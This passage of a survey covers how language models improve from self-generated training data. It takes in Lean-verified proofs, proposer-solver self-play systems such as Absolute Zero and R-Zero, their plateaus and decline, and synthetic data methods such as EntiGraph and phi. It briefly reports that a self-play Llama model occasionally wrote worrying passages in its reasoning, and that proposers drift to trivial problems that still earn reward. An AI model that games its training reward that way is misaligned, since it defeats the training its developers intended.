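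Mistral has outlined the training. According to LeMagIT's *Leanstral 1.5*, mid-training included 6.5 billion tokens of Lean material, some from public code repositories and some from general-purpose language models' attempts to prove theorems. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model submitted a proof, received Lean's error messages and tried again. So part of the improvement is distillation from other models, and the published description doesn't separate it from what Leanstral learned through its own attempts.

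The most striking result came from Claude, a model about which much less is known. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that it came without a paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof. They had used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument.

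The axioms already implied the result, but mathematicians had failed to derive it for 167 years. It is a strong example of how much computation can extract from a small set of rules, though Claude did not work from the rules alone. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided an internal version of Claude towards a promising approach, and Claude then went beyond the mathematics he had mastered. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that his announcement did not name the version. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of its ability came from training on checked proofs.

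The Czech business site e15, in *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, describes verified proofs as ideal training data and a way for AI companies to avoid model collapse. Verification removes one cause of collapse, because errors can't build up from round to round. But it may not prevent the other cause, loss of variety. When Bailey and colleagues generated conjectures without a guide, the problems became less varied and less useful even though every proof was correct.

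### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it can't check that the statement means what its author intended. For example, natural numbers in Lean can't be negative, so 3 − 5 gives 0. The statement "n − 5 + 5 = n" for every natural number n is therefore false, because n = 3 gives 5. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a translation accidentally requires a number to be both above 3 and below 2, any conclusion follows, and Lean will correctly accept a proof that doesn't solve the original problem.

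Such errors are common even in standard tests. Before testing AlphaProof, Hubert and colleagues corrected statements in the miniF2F benchmark that were false or had contradictory conditions. Bailey and colleagues started with 5,000 machine-translated problems and removed the third that another language model had classified as impossible to prove because of translation errors.

AlphaGeometry ran into the same trouble with a problem from the 2004 IMO. The original requires a proof that a certain point lies between B and C, but the translation required only a proof that it lies on the line through B and C. AlphaGeometry correctly proved the translated version and showed that one of its conditions was unnecessary, but it did not prove that the point lies between B and C.

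Translation may also affect which subjects a prover learns. AlphaProof's translator handled 81 per cent of the algebra problems in its IMO test correctly, but only 33 per cent of the combinatorics problems. AlphaProof itself solved 73 per cent of past IMO algebra problems and 20 per cent of those in combinatorics. Poor practice material could partly explain this gap, although combinatorics may simply be harder for AlphaProof. Human experts also found combinatorics hard to translate, and on the first day they failed to translate one of the 2024 combinatorics problems.

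When Alpöge announced his proof, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* warned that reviewers would have to check whether the theorem in the file was really the Riemann Hypothesis. International Business Times reports that two independent tools confirmed that it matched the statement already in Mathlib. When a model invents a new conjecture, there is no existing statement to compare it with, so a person has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, though not the millions of lines that prove it.

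## Language models that set their own problems

Lean can check a proof of any statement written in its language, so Minimo and STP could train on conjectures they had invented. An invented problem in ordinary mathematics or programming has no such checker and no answer key. Two systems from 2025 each use a *proposer*, a copy of a language model that writes problems, and a *solver*, a copy that answers them. To supply the missing answer key, one system uses a computer to work out the answers, and the other takes a vote among the solver's attempts.

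### Absolute Zero: Python as the judge

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and an interpreter runs the program to get the output. For example, a program that adds up the even numbers in a list gives 6 for the input [1, 2, 4]. Hiding the program, the input or the output creates a problem to solve.

- *Deduction.* The solver gets the program and the input, and has to predict the output.
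- *Abduction.* The solver gets the program and the output, and has to find an input. The answer [2, 4] is as good as the original, because the interpreter checks only that the program returns 6.
- *Induction.* The solver gets a few inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write a program that also works on inputs it hasn't seen.

The interpreter also rejects proposed programs that crash or return nothing, and it runs each program twice to catch any whose output varies. A filter blocks software packages that could damage the computer.

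A single model plays both roles and learns from both. As solver, it earns 1 for a correct answer. As proposer, it earns a reward that depends on r, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − r, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

This formula seems to favour the hardest problem that the solver can ever get right, but the solver makes only a limited number of attempts. If the true success rate is q and the solver makes n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

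(1 − q) − (1 − q)ⁿ

With eight attempts, a problem that the solver gets right 2 per cent of the time earns an average reward of only 0.13, because all eight attempts usually fail. The average reward peaks at 0.65, when the solver succeeds about 26 per cent of the time.

The proposer's prompt includes some of its earlier problems and an instruction to produce something different. The researchers started the process with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they note that the model could have started without it.

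The table shows average percentage scores on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall gain weights the two subjects equally.

| Model | Programming, before and after | Mathematics, before and after | Overall gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 51.2, 54.9 | 18.8, 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6, 61.6 | 23.9, 39.1 | 10.2 |
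| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0, 63.6 | 20.2, 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5, 31.6 | 3.4, 6.8 | 3.2 |

The 7-billion-weight Coder model averaged 50.4 per cent overall without practising on any mathematics problems. The best comparable model in the study, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems, averaged 48.6. Zhao and colleagues contrast the Coder model's 15-point gain in mathematics with an average gain of 0.65 points for models trained on curated programming problems. That contrast is partly unfair, because four of those six models started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 in mathematics. The two that started from the same Coder model as Absolute Zero still gained only 3.6 and 4.6 points.

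The starting scores probably understate what the models could already do. Before self-play training, the 14-billion-parameter model did worse in mathematics than the 7-billion-parameter one, which suggests that it had abilities that did not show in its test score. When Zhao and colleagues started with the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B instead of the Coder version, its score rose by 3.2 points in programming and 10.9 in mathematics, bringing the overall average to about 46.8 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the model's developers trained from the same base by conventional methods, scores 46.7. Self-play therefore brought the model to about the same average as the developers' own training did, without using their training examples.

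Llama gained the least, less than a Llama model trained on human-written mathematics problems, which gained 4.5 points. Zhao and colleagues report that their Llama model occasionally wrote worrying passages in its reasoning, and they call for safety-aware training of such systems.

### R-Zero: the majority answer as the label

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of one base model separately, one as proposer and the other as solver, without the interpreter. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps of a round.

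1. The proposer writes a batch of questions.
2. The solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer becomes the label, which training treats as correct.
3. The proposer earns 1 − 2|p − 1/2| for each question, where p is the share of the solver's answers that match the label.
4. A program groups questions with similar wording and subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the group. Otherwise the proposer could earn full rewards by writing one good question many times.
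5. The solver trains on new questions for which p is close to a half, and earns 1 for each answer that matches the label.

The next table compares the proposer's rewards in the two systems for a question attempted ten times. It leaves out R-Zero's penalty for repetition. The first column shows correct answers for Absolute Zero and answers matching the majority for R-Zero.

| Attempts out of ten | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
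|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | Cannot occur |

R-Zero favours questions that split the solver's answers evenly. If the label is correct, the solver succeeds on half its attempts at such a question, which is the rate at which a verdict carries the most information. But the label may be wrong. If the solver gives the right answer three times, one particular wrong answer five times, and two other answers once each, then p is 0.5, the proposer earns the full reward, and training makes the wrong answer more likely. This should happen more often as the questions get harder, because the solver is less likely to be right.

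Even so, R-Zero improved the models it trained. Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion weights, gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on tests of general reasoning. On the project page, Huang and colleagues report smaller gains in general reasoning after three rounds, of 3.81 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 3.65 for OctoThinker-3B.

Wang and colleagues ran both systems again on the Qwen3 models. In mathematics, R-Zero raised the 4-billion-weight model's average score from 42.6 to 48.9 per cent, and Absolute Zero raised it to 46.5. On the 8-billion-weight model, R-Zero gained 5.4 points and Absolute Zero gained 3.4. R-Zero's larger gains don't show that a majority vote is a better judge than an interpreter, because its questions are closer to the tests. Wang and colleagues also write that they gave every method the same verifier, so Absolute Zero may have lost its main advantage.

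Later systems change how the proposer earns its reward. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards questions on which three frozen versions of the solver disagree, but still uses the majority answer as the label. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that learns alongside the proposer and solver, for tasks without a single right answer.

### What "zero data" leaves out

Both papers have "zero data" in their titles, meaning that this stage of training uses no human-written problems or answers. But both loops, like R1-Zero, start with a model pretrained on a vast amount of human text, including mathematics and code.

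Absolute Zero also depends on the Python interpreter, which, like AlphaGo Zero's simulator, computes consequences that the model would often get wrong. R-Zero has no equivalent of the interpreter. It learns only from the model's own output, apart from the researchers' instructions, its reward formulas and its checks on format and repetition.

Pretraining also determines which problems a proposer generates. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several models write 1,000 requests each without any examples, and found that the models concentrated on markedly different topics. They measured variety with the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct kinds of item in a collection. DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5 wrote the most varied requests, scoring 12.0 and 11.1.

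Yu and colleagues then supplied 175 existing instructions as seed material. The best of four ways of using them raised the variety score to 29.1, higher than the 20.0 of the instructions themselves. This modestly supports Amodei's argument, because a small amount of outside text more than doubled the variety of what a model generated. The experiment did not test whether a solver learns more from the more varied requests.

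*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds such seeds to R-Zero. The proposer receives a few human-written examples and is rewarded for writing questions similar to them, which should keep its questions sensible as training continues. The solver trains on both the human-written questions and the proposer's. Without human examples, the method reduces to R-Zero.

### The generation-verification gap

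R-Zero raises the question of how a solver can learn from its own answers when it doesn't know the correct one. Yuda Song and colleagues address this in *Mind the Gap* (2024) with the *generation-verification gap*, which is the improvement in a model's answers when the model filters them with its own judgement.

Suppose a share a of the answers is right, and the model's judgement keeps a fraction φ of the right ones and ψ of the wrong ones. After filtering, the share of right answers is

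aφ / (aφ + (1 − a)ψ)

If 40 per cent of the model's answers are right, and it filters them by keeping 90 per cent of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, about 55 per cent of the remaining answers are right. This is about 15 points above the model's original accuracy, and training on the filtered answers can move the model towards 55 per cent.

A model can teach itself even when it judges less accurately than it answers. Suppose it answers correctly 90 per cent of the time but its judge is right only 80 per cent of the time, keeping 80 per cent of the right answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Filtering would still raise the share of right answers to 97 per cent. The ratio of φ to ψ is what matters, as it was for the verifiers that Feng and colleagues studied, and the gap is positive whenever φ is larger.

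Larger models don't always have larger gaps. *Mind the Gap* reports relative gaps for Qwen 1.5 models on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. With one method of self-checking, the gap was 7.46 per cent for the 7-billion-weight model and −6.09 per cent for the 14-billion-weight one. With another method, in which the model reasoned before scoring an answer, the gap was between about 1 and 2.5 per cent for every model from 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

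R-Zero uses the majority vote among the solver's answers as the judge and trains the solver to match it, which closes the gap between solver and judge. If 60 per cent of the solver's answers to a question agree, training pushes that share towards 100. Once all the answers agree, the vote provides no further training signal, even if they are all wrong. Progress then depends on the proposer finding questions on which the solver's answers still differ and the majority is still usually right.

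An interpreter keeps its advantage for longer because it rejects every wrong answer, however confident the model is. It loses that advantage only when the solver gets all of the proposer's problems right, so the remaining danger is that the proposer stops writing useful problems.

### Self-judgement compared with an answer key

Measuring how much a model loses by judging itself requires problems with known answers that can be hidden from the model. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Anna says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. Ben can't be a knight, because then Anna would be one too and her statement would be false. So Ben is a knave and Anna is a knight. A puzzle with three people has eight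 possible combinations of knights and knaves, and one with eight people has 256.

The puzzles in this study are fixed, so there is no proposer. The model, from Google's Gemma 3 family, writes several solutions to each puzzle and then judges each one several times. A solution counts as right or wrong only if enough of its judgements agree, and the researchers discard the rest. Training then makes the solutions judged right more probable than those judged wrong. In a more elaborate version, the model also explains what is wrong with a solution and tries to correct it.

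Qi and colleagues trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training | 1 billion weights | 4 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 31.0 | 47.5 |
| Model judges its own solutions | 8.4 | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Model also revises its solutions | 7.8 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| Answer key judges the solutions | 12.5 | 46.6 | 53.6 |

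The scores in the second row are somewhat inflated, because they come from the best of four settings for how many judgements had to agree. For the smallest model, the other three settings lowered the score. The 12-billion-weight model came within a point of the result with an answer key, so on these puzzles a model that judges its own work well enough appears to do nearly as well without one.

Repeating the process helped less each time. The 4-billion-weight model reached 40.7 per cent after one round, 43.3 after two and 44.1 after three. It reached 44.8 per cent when it moved on to puzzles with four and five people after the first round. When the researchers used an answer key for the second round instead, the score rose from 40.7 to 53.2 per cent, and the share of six- to eight-person puzzles solved rose from 17.5 to 30.2 per cent.

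That answer key contains very little information. The solution to a three-person puzzle is three yes-or-no facts, which a short program can find by testing all eight combinations. This small external signal made a large difference, as Amodei's argument predicts, but the model could not produce an equally good one itself.

Qi and colleagues conclude that self-judgement mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. In their tests, the chance of at least one correct solution in 32 attempts hardly changed. The gains were also smaller outside the puzzles. After training on 20,000 general reasoning problems, many without checkable answers, the 4-billion-weight model's score on MATH-500 rose from 75.8 to 77.4 per cent.

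They also gave the puzzles to two released Absolute Zero models with 7 billion weights, which solved 5.1 and 8.5 per cent, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 18.1 per cent. This is a reason to doubt that practice with programs improves reasoning in general, but without scores for the underlying base models, it doesn't show that self-play on Python problems did any harm.

### Rise, plateau and decline

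The gains reported for these loops usually come from the first few rounds. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that R-Zero peaks early and then gets worse, and that Absolute Zero's proposer tends to fall back on trivial programs that return their input. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that trained repeatedly on their own selected answers to mathematics problems. A 7-billion-weight model rose from 45.3 to 50.6 per cent by the third round, and a 1.5-billion-weight one from 37.1 to 40.3. Further rounds improved the models little or made them worse.

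Wang and colleagues ran such loops for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. In the run they examined most closely, accuracy on held-out MATH problems peaked at round 4 and then fell far below its earlier level. They sampled eight solutions to each of 500 problems at several points.

| Round | Correct on one attempt | At least one of eight correct | Different correct methods per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
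| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

This is worse than the drop in pass@k that Yue and colleagues found after ordinary training on verifiable rewards, because here success on a single attempt also fell. The shrinking number of methods resembles model collapse.

Wang and colleagues describe this run inconsistently. In one place they call it R-Zero, and in another a "vanilla" loop that they built without R-Zero's way of selecting questions and rewarding the proposer. They say the vanilla loop checked answers against the true ones, but don't explain where the true answers to a model's newly invented questions came from. Their run of R-Zero proper lasted longer before it declined, peaking at 48.7 per cent in round 9 and ending at 44.3.

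If the vanilla loop did use true answers, wrong labels can't explain its decline. A likelier cause is that it kept practising solutions it already produced, at the expense of less common ones. Other work that Wang and colleagues cite also points to the choice of problems, with one group finding that the filter on invented training tasks matters more for stability than the design of the reward. This fits what Bailey and colleagues found when they ran their conjecturer without a guide.

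The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. In another table in the same paper, the untrained model solves 68.0 per cent of a MATH test, more than any of the 15-round runs reached. The paper gives no reason for the difference, so only comparisons between rounds of the same run are reliable.

### Measuring what a round adds

Accuracy shows a decline only after it has happened. To get an earlier warning without an answer key, Wang and colleagues measure how much each round's text differs from the previous round's. They call this difference the *learnable information gain*.

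After each round, they train a small language model, Pythia-160M, on that round's questions and answers. It has 160 million weights and goes through the text once. It doesn't have to solve anything, only to predict the next token. Its average cost on a piece of text x is

ℓ(x) = −(1/|x|) Σ log M(next token | tokens before it)

where |x| is the number of tokens and M is the small model's probability for each. Predictable text has a low cost. The gain of round t is the difference between two averages, both from the small model trained on round t − 1:

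C_t = average cost of round t's text − average cost of round t − 1's text

Suppose the small model has an average loss of 0.8 on the round it trained on and 1.1 on the next. The gain is 0.3, so the new round contains patterns that the old one lacked. If both averages are 0.8, the gain is zero, and the loop is probably repeating the same patterns.

Training stops when the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. In the vanilla run, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues retrospectively applied the rule to six methods, four of which appear here.

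| Method | Best accuracy | Accuracy where the rule stops | Accuracy after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla loop | 43.0% (round 4) | 43.0% (round 4) | 28.9% |
| STaR | 45.4% (round 9) | 44.9% (round 6) | 36.4% |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3% (round 9) | 47.2% (round 7) | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | 48.7% (round 9) | 47.9% (round 8) | 44.3% |

Across all six, the rule gave an average of 46.3 per cent, compared with 39.0 after 15 rounds. Stopping when accuracy on held-out problems no longer rose did slightly better, at 47.0, but that requires problems with known answers. Calculating the measure takes between 1.3 and 4.1 per cent of the computing time.

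Its name promises more than it measures. If the small model fits the previous round exactly, the gain equals

KL(round t, round t − 1) + (entropy of round t − entropy of round t − 1)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the new round's text using probabilities fitted to the old round. The second is the change in how unpredictable the text is. Unlike epiplexity, this measure doesn't separate structure from randomness, so a proposer that started writing random characters would score very highly, although a solver could learn nothing from them. A round that was new but less varied could score zero, because the two terms can cancel. The measure gives a useful warning in these experiments because the loops failed by repeating themselves, but it would probably miss a loop that failed by producing nonsense.

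The alarm also needs adjustment when the subject changes. In a run that switched from mathematics to programming, it came two rounds after the peak when the small model had trained only on mathematics, and one round before the peak when the small model had been retrained on the first round of programming.

### Three proposed requirements

In a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Liu and colleagues argue that better reward formulas won't prevent these plateaus, because a proposer can satisfy any formula while giving the solver nothing new to learn. They set out three requirements for a loop that keeps improving.

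1. *Asymmetry between the roles.* Writing and checking a problem must be easier than solving it. Multiplying two large primes is easy, for example, whereas finding them from their product is hard. As the solver improves, the proposer and the judge must improve with it, or their problems will become too easy.
2. *Growing capacity.* The model needs more weights, or more computation per answer, as the problems become richer. A fixed model eventually can't absorb any more.
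3. *Outside information.* The loop must look for new material, such as documents, and choose it according to what the solver can't yet do. A fixed collection of documents would run out in the same way as the model's own knowledge.

They tested parts of this with Absolute Zero's three kinds of problem, using epiplexity to measure how much structure a solver could learn. Stronger proposers wrote problems with more learnable structure, and induction problems contained much more than the other two kinds. Both results support the claim that the roles and types of problem matter. The result for capacity was less favourable, because the measured structure rose and then fell as the solver got larger. The researchers attribute the fall to large models memorising the problems instead of learning patterns. More capacity could therefore make a loop worse unless the problems change too.

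In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tracked the same quantity during ordinary self-play. It fluctuated widely instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems became repetitive. This confirms that an ordinary loop can fail. Whether the three requirements would prevent the failure is still untested, because the researchers did not train a loop that met them. Neither experiment added outside information. They describe the experiments as diagnostic and note that epiplexity is too new to have been widely validated.

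AlphaGo Zero is evidence against the claim that all three requirements are necessary. In its longest run, a network of fixed size improved for 40 days with no new information beyond the rules. The requirements seem more plausible for language models, because their proposers tend to return to familiar material.

Other studies provide better evidence for the first and third requirements. Bailey and colleagues found that a conjecturer that kept learning did better than a frozen one. Wang and colleagues tested outside information directly. After their loop had stopped, they continued training the model on questions from public mathematics collections that resembled the ones it got wrong. They took only the questions, and the model wrote and judged the answers itself. Its average mathematics score rose from 53.6 to 55.7 per cent, whereas further rounds of invented questions would probably have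 lowered it.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) gives the model access to outside information from the start, training it to answer questions by using a search engine over several steps. The proposer writes difficult questions with checkable answers and adjusts them based on how well the solver does. The paper reports that its models match or exceed strong ones trained on human-written questions and answers. The term "zero data" leaves out even more than usual here, because the model can search a large body of human text while it trains.

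Even so, Liu and colleagues list *Dr. Zero* among the systems that peak early and then decline, so access to documents was evidently not enough to keep it improving. They would say that a loop must also learn which documents to look for, which they admit is hard because the model has to recognise what it doesn't know.

### Small models and short runs

The gains from Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the 15-round runs and the logic-puzzle results all come from models with 14 billion weights or fewer. Within that range, larger models often did better. Absolute Zero's gains grew with the size of the Coder model, and on its own kinds of problem the 3-billion-weight model levelled off while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps. On the logic puzzles, only the 12-billion-weight model could judge and revise its work almost as well as an answer key.

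The negative gap for the 14-billion-weight model in *Mind the Gap* is a reason not to assume that this trend continues in the largest systems. A larger model may be better at judging its own answers, or it may only be more confident in them.

The runs were also short. Wang and colleagues report that each round with the 4-billion-weight model took 8.2 hours of processor time, so 15 rounds took about 123 hours. DeepSeek used about 100,000 processor-hours to train R1-Zero, some 800 times as much. Accuracy had been falling for several rounds when the runs ended, so stopping too soon doesn't fully explain the plateaus. But nobody has published a comparable run on a model of R1-Zero's size, so we don't know whether or when such a loop would decline.

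## Expanding a small body of text into training data

People can often learn a fact from one sentence, but a language model may need to train on text that presents it in hundreds or thousands of different ways. A company's internal documents might state most facts only once or twice. A model can rewrite those documents to produce more training data. But rewriting doesn't produce a game result or a proof that can be checked, so any gain has to come from the original text, the model that rewrites it or the computation spent on rewriting.

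### EntiGraph: writing about connections

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tested a method called EntiGraph on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. The method used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to expand each text in two steps.

1. It read the text and listed the important people, places and ideas in it, which the method calls *entities*.
2. It read the text again, together with two or three of those entities, and wrote about how they are related.

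A text with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, each a different writing task. The output came to 455 million tokens, 350 times the size of the originals. Yang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B, a base model with 8 billion weights, for two passes over this material, mixed with general pretraining text.

The test had 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the books and articles, with four options each. Every question named the text and its author.

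| Model | Access to the texts during the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on EntiGraph's output | None | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Passages found by a search system | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on EntiGraph's output | Passages found by a search system | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.3% |
| GPT-4 | The whole text | 86.1% |

EntiGraph raised accuracy by 16.7 points, or 80 per cent of the 20.9 points that the search system added. Using both was only 2.3 points better than search alone, so the two methods mostly helped with the same questions. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the trained model could also compare two of the articles, although EntiGraph generated no text about two articles together.

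Training on the original texts alone made Llama slightly worse at the test. Training on plain paraphrases did better, but accuracy rose much more slowly than with EntiGraph. Yang and colleagues stopped paraphrasing at 38 million tokens because EntiGraph was already clearly ahead. EntiGraph's accuracy kept rising log-linearly up to the full 455 million tokens.

Different wording alone probably doesn't explain EntiGraph's advantage. In *Continually self-improving AI*, a Stanford thesis that extends this work, Yang (2026) found that only 0.24 per cent of eight-token sequences in EntiGraph's text also appeared in the original, compared with 0.51 per cent for the paraphrases. Both therefore consisted almost entirely of new wording. But while the paraphrases repeat the original's points, EntiGraph's text also covers connections that the original may never state directly.

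The method also worked on a much smaller collection, 15 lecture transcripts from technical courses with 124,000 tokens in total. Training on up to 32 million synthetic tokens raised accuracy on exam questions from 48.3 to 53.9 per cent.

### Why rewriting can teach more than the original

If an article mentions on page 2 that Anna works for Ben, and on page 9 that Ben owns the mill, a model trained on it may learn both facts without learning that Anna works for the mill's owner. Models trained on "A is B" also often can't answer questions that require "B is A". EntiGraph can write out these connections so the model can learn them directly.

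Yang and colleagues describe this process with a simplified mathematical model. A source text contains V entities and directly links one entity to another with probability λ/V, so each entity links to about λ others. The language model memorises the links in its training data and infers no others. EntiGraph repeatedly picks two entities at random. If a chain of stated links leads from the first to the second, EntiGraph writes down a direct link from the first entity to every other entity in the chain.

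When V is large, the share of all possible links that the model knows eventually approaches

(1 − ρ)²

where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1)). If each entity has three links on average, ρ is about 0.06 and the limit is 88 per cent. With 1.5 links, the limit is only 34 per cent. No amount of additional writing can exceed it, because no chain of stated links connects the remaining pairs.

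The model's knowledge grows quickly at first, then roughly with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, and finally levels off. A formula with this shape closely fits EntiGraph's results, but the close fit is only limited support, since a flexible formula can fit many smooth curves. The experiments also stopped before accuracy levelled off, so they don't show where the limit is.

The mathematical model assumes that EntiGraph makes no mistakes. To check this, Yang and his co-authors read 150 sentences from the synthetic text. About half were matters of opinion or interpretation. The source supported 94 per cent of the other 70 or so, but that is a small sample, and they were judging their own method's output.

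### Did the knowledge come from GPT-4?

The trained Llama 3 8B model scored 56.2 per cent, above the 51.3 per cent that GPT-4 scored without the texts, so it can't have learned only what GPT-4 already knew about these books. Some of the gain could still have come from distillation, because GPT-4 is a much stronger model than Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 had each text available when it wrote the synthetic data, and its skill at reading and explaining may have improved that data.

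Yang tested this by replacing GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about the same size as the model being trained. As the amount of generated data grew, the trained model's accuracy rose at the same rate as it had with GPT-4's data. With 334 million tokens, accuracy was lower than with the same amount from GPT-4, but still higher than GPT-4's own score when it couldn't see the texts. A strong generator therefore helps, but the method doesn't require one.

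This is close to self-improvement, although the generator had been fine-tuned to follow instructions and the base model had not. The experiments also ran for only one round, so they don't show whether the improved model could write better training data for its successor.

### The phi models: textbooks written by a teacher

Microsoft's phi models rely much more heavily on the generator's knowledge. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes the training data for phi-1.5, which included about 20 billion tokens of synthetic, textbook-like material on common sense and general knowledge. The researchers chose 20,000 topics to seed this material. Another 7 billion tokens came from the training data of an earlier model, phi-1. Of these, 6 billion were filtered code, the only non-synthetic part of the dataset, so about 78 per cent of the dataset was synthetic.

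If each topic took five tokens to name, the list would contain 100,000 tokens, and the generator would have expanded it 200,000-fold. A topic such as "photosynthesis" contains almost none of what a textbook chapter teaches about it, and the generator supplied the rest from its own training. The expansion is therefore a poor example of Amodei's "little bit of additional information". With EntiGraph, by contrast, the seed material contained the answers to the test questions.

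Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, acknowledge that earlier phi models largely distilled GPT-4. But they report that phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, "substantially surpasses" GPT-4 at answering questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and they take this as evidence that their methods go beyond distillation.

A student can surpass its teacher if the training data is better than the teacher's usual answers. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes how phi-4's synthetic data came from workflows that combined several model-based agents and had a model revise its own output. A revised answer may be better than a first attempt, much as AlphaGo Zero's search chose better moves than its network alone. Phi-4 could then learn to produce in one attempt what GPT-4 produced only after several.

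This explanation is plausible, but phi-4's results don't isolate the effect of the synthetic data. Abdin and colleagues also credit the order and mix of the training data and improvements in the later stages of training. Those stages added further external signals through fine-tuning on example answers and training on pairs of better and worse answers. The training data also included text and code written by people.

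Phi-4 learned from a different model, so it is not an example of a model improving itself, even if the synthetic data accounts for its whole lead over GPT-4. The claim is also limited to technical subjects, where it is often easier to tell a good answer from a bad one. The training run also took a lot of computation. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, it covered 9.8 trillion tokens and took 21 days on 1,920 Nvidia H100 processors. That is about 970,000 processor-hours, nearly ten times as many as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took.

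### Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining: doing without the teacher

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does not use a stronger teacher model. The method uses relationships between documents, which ordinary pretraining largely ignores because it treats each document separately. For example, a research paper and a program that implements its method are different texts based on the same idea.

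1. A program searches the pretraining data for pairs of documents on similar subjects. It discards a pair if the two share any run of 13 tokens, so that the next step doesn't teach copying.
2. The researchers take a model already pretrained on the same data and train it further to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. This model, the *synthesizer*, receives documents from the original data and writes a new one to go with each.
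4. A new model of the same size is pretrained from scratch on the original and synthetic documents together.

The synthesizer gets no instructions about what to change. Given a forum post reviewing San Diego coffee houses, it wrote an essay about espresso machines in one attempt and compared the city's coffee scene with New York's in another.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on a 3-billion-weight model with two training budgets. They compared it with repeating the real data 20 times and with training on far more real data. The scores are the average percentage of correct answers across six question-answering benchmarks.

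| | 200 billion training tokens | 1 trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Real data available | 10 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Synthetic data added | 75 billion tokens | 125 billion tokens |
| Score with repeated real data | 47.7 | 55.4 |
| Score with real and synthetic data | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| Score with far more real data | 53.2 | 57.1 |
| Share of the possible gain recovered | 41.9% | 48.6% |

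So the method recovered a little under half of the gain that more real data would have brought. In the larger experiment, that gain was only 1.73 points, and the synthetic data added 0.84. Some of this may be chance, because in a separate check, two models with almost identical averages differed by five points on one benchmark.

The description "20 times more data" also fits only the smaller experiment. Yang and colleagues didn't have a trillion different tokens for the larger one, so they used 482 billion about twice. Those 482 billion are less than ten times the 50 billion available to the other models. They justify repeating tokens with the same check, in which 200 billion tokens used twice gave nearly the same average as 400 billion used once.

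The comparison gives each final model the same number of training tokens, but it leaves out the computation needed to make the synthetic data. The synthesizer starts from a model that has already gone through a full pretraining run, so the whole process takes more than twice as much computation as training on repeated data. That computation could instead go toward a larger model. When Yang and colleagues trained a 6-billion-weight model on the repeated data, its average rose by 2.69 points, slightly more than the 2.32 points from synthetic data. However, bootstrapping produces a final model half the size, which takes less computation to run. The two approaches might work together.

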